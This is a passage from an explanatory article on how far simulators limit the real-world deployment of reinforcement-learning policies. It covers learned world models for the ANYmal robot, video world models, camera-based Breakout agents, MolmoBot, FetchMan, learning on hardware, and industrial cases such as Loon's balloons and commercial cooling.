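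They also trained a new policy on about an hour of recordings of a competent policy running on the real robot, with no falls or collisions. Such data can be enough when the recorded motion already covers a good way to do the task, because the penalty discourages the new policy from departing from that motion.

However, Li and colleagues say that the penalty alone did not make training fully stable. The recordings also lacked information about which feet were touching the ground, so the calculated rewards were less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest adding data from a physics simulator, but this would bring back the dependence on simulators that their method was meant to remove.

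### An audit of the ANYmal simulator

Li and colleagues released their code, one trained model and one file of recordings. Singh used the papers and code to rebuild the network on a 2017 laptop, and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code before training new models. These had the same basic design as the released model but were trained on much less data. Singh trained the first ones on 7,991 recorded steps, while Li and colleagues report using 6 million, though no file shows exactly which data they used to train the released model.

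Those steps came from 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, with about twenty different speed and turning commands. The file has 10,000 rows, and the robot doesn't fall in any of them.

Singh had no robot, so the tests took place in a physics simulator, a MuJoCo model of ANYmal D that Singh built by hand. Li and colleagues' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, which suggests that the model was realistic enough for a competent policy. Singh then trained one policy in the released model and one in each of three rebuilt models, and ran each for 80 episodes in MuJoCo:

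| | Released model | Three rebuilt models |
|---|---|---|
| Return inside the model | 2.07 | 3.79 to 5.13 |
| Episodes in MuJoCo that ended in a fall | 10% | 100% |
| Distance from the recorded data, relative to Li and colleagues' policy | 1.9 times | 6.6 to 7.9 times |

The policies with the highest imagined returns failed completely in MuJoCo, although they had fallen in at most 0.2% of episodes inside the rebuilt models. Singh also gave the rebuilt models the true movements leading up to real falls, and the models predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

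The distances in the table help explain this. The failing policies reached states and took actions unlike any in the recordings, where the models' predictions were guesses. Only about 13% of the commands used to train the policies were close to a recorded one.

The released model also predicted falls unreliably, missing all eight falls of its own policy. That policy stayed much closer to the recorded motion, so it may have depended less on fall predictions. Two later policies trained in the released model fell in about a third of episodes. Singh could train each policy for only 500 rounds on a laptop, compared with up to 2,500 in Li and colleagues' settings.

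### Why the penalty was not enough

The three rebuilt models had only one output part each, so their policies trained without a disagreement penalty. Singh therefore used the same recordings to build a model with five parts, and trained two policies in it with the penalty. One policy stood still and the other fell in every MuJoCo episode.

Singh also measured how well disagreement reflects error in the released model. Disagreement ranked predictions by error well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. But it was much smaller than the error, and had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps to match the errors' typical size.

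Raising λ would easily correct a constant shortfall, but it can't easily correct a growing one. A λ that is right for the first step makes the penalty almost five times too small by the hundredth, while raising λ to suit the hundredth step makes the penalty on the first almost five times too large.

Part of the problem is that the five output parts share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Singh's companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), gives another cause. After each step, the released code feeds the average of the five predictions back to each part, so the differences between the predictions can't build up as the model's errors do. Letting each part continue from its own predictions partly corrected this.

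Singh next tried to solve the data problem by generating 6 million steps in MuJoCo, including data from weaker policies and random movements. A model trained on this data, and for longer than the released model, predicted MuJoCo's motion better at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran Li and colleagues' walking policy inside the new model, 39% of the imagined episodes ended in a fall, compared with none inside the released model.

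A policy trained in a version of the learned simulator that had received less training learned to end the simulated episode after one step, because the disagreement penalty outweighed the reward for walking. Singh later found that the models' inputs had been badly scaled and that the models had trained on only about a tenth of the data, or a fifth in the longer training run, so this result doesn't show that more data can't help.

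Small changes to the released model could also make it unusable for policy training. Singh briefly trained 18 copies on MuJoCo data. All of them became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. Singh doesn't know why. One possible explanation is that the output parts disagreed more after this training, which increased the penalty for walking.

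The most promising check was to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each simulator. How well the policy followed its commands ranked the released model and the 18 copies better than eight-step error did. However, the check may mainly measure how much each copy differed from the released model. It also needs a working policy, which a team with a new robot may not have.

### Video world models

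Other world models predict what a camera will see. Researchers often build them by taking a large network that generates video and training it further to respond to a robot's actions. Such a model can simulate a towel being folded without anybody writing equations for cloth.

An engineer can use a video world model to evaluate a finished policy or to train one. Singh's test with a known walking policy was a kind of evaluation, though its purpose was to judge the simulator. For evaluation, the model mainly has to rank policies correctly, and the policy doesn't change in response to the model's errors. WorldGym, a 2026 project, uses a world model for evaluation. Training is more demanding, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. If the same model then evaluates that policy, it will probably reward the same exploits.

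*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a video world model to train *vision-language-action* policies for robot arms, which choose movements from camera images and a written instruction. The policies had first learned by imitating demonstrations. The world model generated video of each attempt, and another network judged whether the task had succeeded. In one example, the video showed the arm grasping an object, but the same actions failed on the real robot. Training on such false successes would teach the policy to repeat the failed grasp.

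Jiang and colleagues took three measures against this. They kept the first camera image as a fixed reference, so the scene would drift less as the video continued. They started some imagined episodes just before a difficult moment, such as a grasp the policy had recently failed, which gave errors less time to build up. After a period of training, they recorded the improved policy and used those recordings to update the world model.

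The real-world tests used two robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 attempts per task. WMPO, an earlier method, also trains policies inside a video world model but mostly treats it as an ordinary simulator.

| Average success on the real robot | Franka Panda | AgileX Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| WMPO | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 80.0% | 28.9% |

These results are good evidence that training in a video world model can improve a real robot's performance. The gains varied by task, with performance rising from 37% to 87% for picking up a banana but only from 10% to 20% for folding a towel. The hardware comparison doesn't show how much each of the three measures contributed.

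In the simulated benchmark LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues also compared WoVR with reinforcement learning run directly in the benchmark, allowing each method 2,500 recorded episodes per group of tasks. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, direct training raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. With the world model, the policy could practise many more times than with the 2,500 episodes alone. WMPO reached 50.9% overall but made no progress on the longest tasks, where prediction errors have more time to accumulate.

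*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also updates its world model with recordings of the improved policy, and reports that two rounds raised real-world success on two tasks by 36.7% and 26.6%. It includes near-misses in its training data because video models often don't show the small difference in movement that makes a grasp fail. The ANYmal recordings had no comparable examples because they contained no falls.

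*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate how reliable each imagined episode is, and gives unreliable ones less influence on the policy. It bases this estimate on signs such as inconsistent depth or an arm that departs from its expected path. The method outperformed its competitors on LIBERO, but the paper acknowledges that hand-chosen signs may miss some kinds of error.

Video models also take a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues' model generates 23 frames a second, while physics simulators can compute millions of steps a second for a simple arm. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Horizon Imagination, a method that reduces the computation by generating several future frames in parallel. The survey also reports that Dreamer 4 trained an agent to play Minecraft inside a video world model learned largely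 from existing recordings.

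## How far the simulator limits deployment

The simulator is the bottleneck if improving it would help the deployed robot more than improving anything else. To test this, researchers would ideally change one thing at a time and measure the effect on the real robot. Few projects set out to do that, but several have changed the network or the training method while keeping the simulator fixed, and others have used no simulator.

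### A video game played through a camera

One of the worst reported transfers involves a video game rather than a robot. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They built three versions of the task. In the simulation, the agent receives the game's image directly and the game waits for each action. In the second version, a camera films the screen, but the game still waits. In the full physical system, the game runs on a separate computer at 60 frames per second and doesn't wait for the agent's actions. The agent controls it through a device that imitates a keyboard and holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

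They scored the agents relative to random play and an average human player:

```
normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)
```

Zhou and colleagues trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps, using the same algorithm, and tested each in 100 games. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

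| Tested in | Agent trained in simulation | Agent trained in the same version | Training time in that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.3 days |
| Camera, game waits | 0.006 | 0.65 | 8.2 days |
| Camera and keyboard, game doesn't wait | 0.02 | 0.49 | 19.1 days |

The ball and bricks follow the same program in all three versions, so the simulator's dynamics were exact. The simulator left out the delays and the camera's blur, distortion, dimmer picture and altered colours. The camera alone made the simulation-trained agent play roughly at random, so this test can't show how much harm the delays would have done. The agents trained in place scored 0.65 without real-time play and 0.49 with it, which suggests that timing matters too, though one agent per version is weak evidence.

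These results support the bottleneck claim, because the same algorithm did far better when it trained in the environment where it would be used. However, this simulator would have been easy to improve. Zhou and colleagues used a standard algorithm and don't report blurring or shifting the simulated images or delaying the actions, which are all common forms of domain randomisation.

The agents trained in place were also fragile. Moving the cropped part of the camera image up by five pixels reduced both agents' scores to about 0.02. The agents depended on the single fixed view they had trained with, and since they had never used a simulator, the failure can't be attributed to one.

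### Tasks that are hard to simulate

Adding blur and delay to a simulator takes a few lines of code, but cloth, turbulent air and people are much harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some physical processes are chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting conditions grows until even a perfect model can't reproduce a particular run. A policy may not need the simulator to match a particular run, since a drone can train for turbulence if the simulated gusts have realistic strengths and durations. But simulators often leave such disturbances out or replace them with simple random noise, which lacks the patterns of real gusts or rough ground.

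The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) excluded soft objects from one of the largest simulated datasets for robot arms. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which describes the project, explains that the data could cover only objects and tasks that the team could simulate accurately. These were limited to rigid objects and objects with joints, such as doors and drawers. The simulator clearly limits deployment for soft objects, and the available substitutes are still weak. For example, training in a video world model raised one robot's success at folding a towel only from 10% to 20%.

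Tasks among people are harder still, because real-world trial and error is often unacceptable too. A delivery robot could learn how pedestrians react to bad driving only by driving badly near them. Recordings of careful driving don't contain those reactions, so any simulation of them is guesswork.

### Robots trained entirely on simulated data

Simulation has recently worked much better for rigid objects. Ai2's MolmoBot policy learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no data from real robots. Scripted planners produced the demonstrations using exact object positions, and the network learned to imitate these demonstrations from camera images and a written instruction. The simulator varied the lighting, surface textures, camera positions, friction and inertia.

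MolmoBot controlled a real Franka arm in pick-and-place tests in four settings at two institutions. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts. π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2% of 120 attempts. Any errors in the simulator did not prevent MolmoBot from outperforming π0.5 in these tests.

The choice of network also made a large difference. A network with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 46.5% of attempts when trained on MolmoBot's simulated data. MolmoBot's own network raised the success rate by about 33 percentage points with no change to the simulator.

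*MolmoB0T* credits the transfer to the scale and diversity of the data, but its experiments support scale more strongly than diversity. In a simpler object-picking task, success rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 10,000 to 50,000. Adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real arm, and adding more simulated environments made little difference in simulation or on the real arm. Each real-world result in this comparison came from only 30 attempts, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

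MolmoBot also had little chance to learn exploits, because it learned by imitating planners rather than by searching for behaviour that raised a simulated score. Its success shows that the simulator could produce useful examples, but it is harder to build a simulator that reinforcement learning can't exploit.

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, guided by cameras on its head and wrist. The policy first imitated 150,000 scripted demonstrations, each in a different simulated scene. The demonstrations contained about 650 hours of robot experience and took about 40 hours to generate on one graphics card. Reinforcement learning then improved the policy with a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 for failing.

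The method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same policy eight times from an identical starting state, with random variation in its actions. It then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

```
advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)
```

Here Rᵢ is the return of attempt i. If six of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the program discards the group. The method needs a simulator because nobody can return a real robot and room to exactly the same state eight times.

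| Policy | Success in simulation (100 attempts) | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67% | 56.7% of 30 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% of 30 |
| Imitation only, with a different vision network | 42% | 0% of 10 |
| Imitation only, with absolute joint targets | 45% | 0% of 10 |

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points in simulation and about 17 on the robot. The gap between the simulated and real success rates stayed near 10 points, so there is no sign that the policy improved by exploiting the simulator. The improvement on the robot was five more successes in 30 attempts, which could be partly luck. The simulated figures are probably a little high, because Rayyan and colleagues report the saved version of each policy that did best on the same 100 starting positions used to calculate those figures.

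The final policy failed in 27% of real attempts and 17% of simulated ones. If the real scenes were about as difficult as the simulated ones, making the simulator match reality exactly would lower the real failure rate by only about 10 percentage points. The remaining failures would persist because the policy hadn't fully learned the task even in simulation.

More demonstrations didn't help either. Success in simulation was 67% with both 50,000 and 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues blame the script that generated the demonstrations, which switched from walking to reaching based on information the policy couldn't see. The policy had to use a single pair of images to guess when to switch, and it often reached for the bowl from too far away until reinforcement learning taught it to walk closer first.

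The last two rows of the table show how much can depend on choices outside the simulator. In one, the researchers replaced the DINOv3 vision network with SigLIP. In the other, the policy output absolute joint angles instead of changes from the current pose. With either change, performance in simulation fell by 22 to 25 points and the robot failed all ten trials, although ten failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. MolmoBot also used a SigLIP vision network and transferred well, so what matters is apparently how the network works with the rest of the system.

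Both projects covered fairly narrow tasks. FetchMan's tested policy picks up only bowls. A version for many kinds of object succeeded 62% of the time in simulation. It was noticeably less reliable on the robot, though the researchers didn't measure its success rate there.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

Ben Recht, who works on machine learning and control at UC Berkeley, argues in the blog post *Reticulating Splines* that nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be. Engineers expect a simple model to be enough if the controller can act quickly and forcefully, but they can't say how quickly or forcefully without trying it.

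Recht also argues that more detail doesn't always help. In one study of autonomous driving, a simple model of a car's motion that ignored forces and updated at a low rate worked as well as a more accurate one. One reason is that a controller can influence and measure only a few things about a system, and the relationship between those few can be simple even when the system is complicated. For example, many complex circuits behave from the outside like a single resistor. The robotic fish that swam in a pool after training with a crude water model fits this view.

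But Recht doesn't claim that crude models are safe. Two systems can behave almost identically under one controller and completely differently under another. A small example shows how. Let x be a robot's tilt, and let the controller apply a correction u = kx:

```
x_next = a x + b u = (a + b k) x
```

A recording made with one value of k is enough to determine the sum a + bk, but not a or b separately. Suppose the old controller used k = −0.5 and the new policy uses k = −1.5.

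| | Robot with a = 1, b = 1 | Robot with a = 1.5, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt multiplies by, old controller | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tilt multiplies by, new policy | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With the old controller, both robots halve their tilt at every step, so their recordings are identical. With the new policy, both sway from side to side, but the first still recovers while the second sways further each time and falls over.

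Engineers can sometimes identify an expensive robot's parameters even though its built-in controllers are always running, so Recht's conclusion that the controllers make this impossible is too strong as a general rule. If engineers add a known extra command to the controller's own, they can find b from the robot's response to that command, and then work out a. ANYmal's engineers got some information of this sort from the swinging of its legs while it was suspended.

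Recht's broader warning, that a model has to be right "in exactly the right places", is harder to answer because usually nobody can identify those places beforehand. Randomising the parameters moves the problem to choosing their distribution. Recht adds a result from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for uncertain systems. When a machine has many inputs and outputs, considering each error separately can make it look stable even though a combination of errors would make it unstable.

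Most teams therefore alternate between testing on a robot and fixing the simulator, which Recht admits has worked well so far. Access to a robot can thus limit progress as much as the simulator does. Even the racing drone's designers needed a short real flight to correct their simulator.

### Learning on the machine

A team can avoid the simulator's errors by training on hardware. Lupu and colleagues, whose four-legged robot Open Ant had exploited its simulator by jittering its feet, also trained the robot from scratch in the real world. They ran five 80-minute trials with each of two algorithms.

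SARSA(λ), the simpler algorithm, estimates the return from each of eight preset leg movements and usually chooses the one with the highest estimate. With it, the robot learned to walk at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour in all five trials. Soft actor-critic, which trains neural networks and reuses past experience, also taught the robot to walk stably in every trial, both on the standard robot and on a cheaper version with plastic gears.

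Lupu and colleagues still did much of the preparation in simulation. They chose the settings for SARSA(λ) by trying 100 combinations with ten random seeds each. At 80 minutes a run, those 1,000 runs would have taken about eight weeks of continuous operation on the real robot. They also checked several changes to soft actor-critic in simulation before relying on them.

The researchers designed the robot and its task around the limits of training on hardware. The legs can't hit each other, and the robot can keep walking if it rolls onto its back. The rewarded direction reverses when the robot leaves a small circle, so nobody has to carry it back to the start. They considered a humanoid early on, but someone would have had to pick it up whenever it fell.

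Even so, people had to untangle the robot's cables, and a broken leg interrupted one trial for about ten minutes. In a stress test with a heavy load, a knee motor on the cheaper version overheated and shut down after half an hour. The environment also changed as the feet wore through and dust from the wooden floor altered the friction.

Training on hardware can work for harder tasks if a team can afford it. Zhou and colleagues describe a project by Google and UC Berkeley in which seven robot arms made 580,000 real grasps to train a policy, which then succeeded in 96% of its test grasps.

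As Lupu and colleagues write, learning on hardware avoids simulator exploits because the robot trains under the true dynamics. But training on hardware can still reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a well-known case in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a real circuit board, aiming to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some high-scoring circuits generated no signal of their own and instead acted as radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers.

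This behaviour was a case of reward misspecification, because the score rewarded an oscillating output whatever its source. It wasn't an exploit in the sense used here, since every part of it obeyed the laws of physics. It also created a performance gap without any simulator, because a circuit that depends on a nearby computer stops working when moved to another room. The *Breakout* agents that failed after a five-pixel shift had the same weakness. Training on hardware removes the difference between simulated and real physics, but the laboratory can still differ from the place where the machine will be used.

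### Real data for robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large network trained on data from many tasks, which engineers can adapt to new ones. Sergey Levine is a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5. In the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025), he argues that robot foundation models need real robot data above all. He compares simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers to sporks, which serve as both spoon and fork but do neither job well.

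Levine argues that substitute data helps only with behaviour that works both in the substitute and on the robot, and that the designer has to decide in advance how the two correspond. A more capable network makes this harder because it is better at distinguishing simulated images from real ones and can learn to act differently in each. The designer can hide the differences from the network, but this also removes information it could have used. Levine still accepts substitute data as a supplement.

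MolmoBot beat the model from Levine's company, which is strong evidence against the claim that real robot data is indispensable, at least for picking up and placing rigid objects. Yet its designers kept the vision network fixed during training so that it wouldn't adapt to the quirks of simulated images, a precaution that fits Levine's argument. The network had already learned from a huge collection of images, so MolmoBot's knowledge of what things look like didn't come from the simulator alone. *MolmoB0T* also acknowledges that reliable deployment may require data from the place where the robot will work, including data on the robot's own failures.

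Reinforcement learning can use those failures directly. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes one method. A policy already trained on demonstrations attempted tasks on real robots, and people corrected some of its mistakes. A second network then estimated which actions had improved the chance of success, and the policy was trained to prefer them. Physical Intelligence reports that this more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. The tasks included making espresso and folding laundry, which involve liquids and cloth that simulators handle badly.

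A company reported these results for its own product, and the method needs robots and people to watch them. But starting from a competent policy avoids much of the flailing that makes training from scratch on hardware so destructive. For soft materials, this method is currently more convincing than waiting for a better simulator.

### Balloons and cooling systems

Two industrial projects made opposite choices about simulation, and both worked. Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines, so to stay near a place on the ground, they rose or sank until they found a wind blowing in a useful direction.

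Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy on winds simulated from historical weather data, with random variation added to represent errors and missing detail. In a 39-day test over the Pacific Ocean, the policy kept balloons within 50 kilometres of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's previous controller. Lupu and colleagues count balloon navigation among the successes that relied on experts to choose which dynamics to simulate.

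Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021 because the company couldn't reduce its costs enough to build a lasting business, and more accurate wind simulation would have done little to change that.

The cooling project reportedly used no simulator for training. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. The system learned from the operating records of real cooling equipment, then controlled the equipment in live experiments at two sites, saving about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other. The work built on Google's earlier control of its own data centres. Engineers from that earlier project later founded Phaidra, which sells similar control systems to industry.

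The difference in approach makes sense given what each team had to predict. A balloon has no noticeable effect on the wind, so a team can test any policy, even one no balloon has followed, against a record of last year's winds. The temperature in a cooling system depends on what its controller does, so old records contain only the results of settings already used. A policy that learns from them has to stay fairly close to those settings or test new ones cautiously on the real equipment.

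A balloon flight is also expensive and may take weeks to show whether a policy works, whereas a building needs cooling every day anyway and its control system already collects the data. Because buildings differ in equipment and layout, an accurate simulator of one might be of little use for another.

### Limits that a better simulator would leave in place

Reinforcement learning policies often go untested outside the simulator for reasons that have little to do with the simulator's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues review studies of buildings, road traffic, trains and rivers in which the policies did well in simulation but nobody tried them on the real system. In one, researchers used ten years of weather records from two cities to train a policy to run a building's heating, lighting, blinds and windows, but they had no building to test it in. In another, researchers built a physical model of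 a river to study flood control but tested their learned policy only in simulation.

Access to the physical system depends partly on money and partly on safety. A policy that switches a power grid's circuit breakers in the wrong order, or too quickly, could cause a fire. A railway operator won't allow a trial until somebody shows that the simulator predicts what the trains will do, however good the simulated scores are. A more accurate simulator would make that easier to show, but the evidence still has to come from real trains.

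Reward design is a separate problem from simulator accuracy. In the building study, the reward had to balance energy use against occupants' comfort. Even a simulator that perfectly predicted the temperature of every room couldn't determine how much discomfort to accept for a given reduction in energy use.

Sensing and memory can also limit a policy even when the physics is good. FetchMan's policy acts on its current images and joint readings and has no memory, which is partly why it had trouble determining when to stop walking. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that a short history of observations would help, but they lacked the computing power to test this. They also kept the humanoid's walking controller fixed, so the robot can't widen its stance to reach further or brace itself to lift something heavy.

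Hardware faults can make it impossible to tell whether the simulator limited a deployment. Ai2 tested a version of MolmoBot on a two-armed mobile robot that had to pull open three real doors. The policy had succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but the real robot grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Opening a door depends on friction and contact, so a poor simulator could have caused the drop. But hardware faults also disrupted the trials, and with only nine attempts the researchers could not separate the robot's failures from the simulator's.
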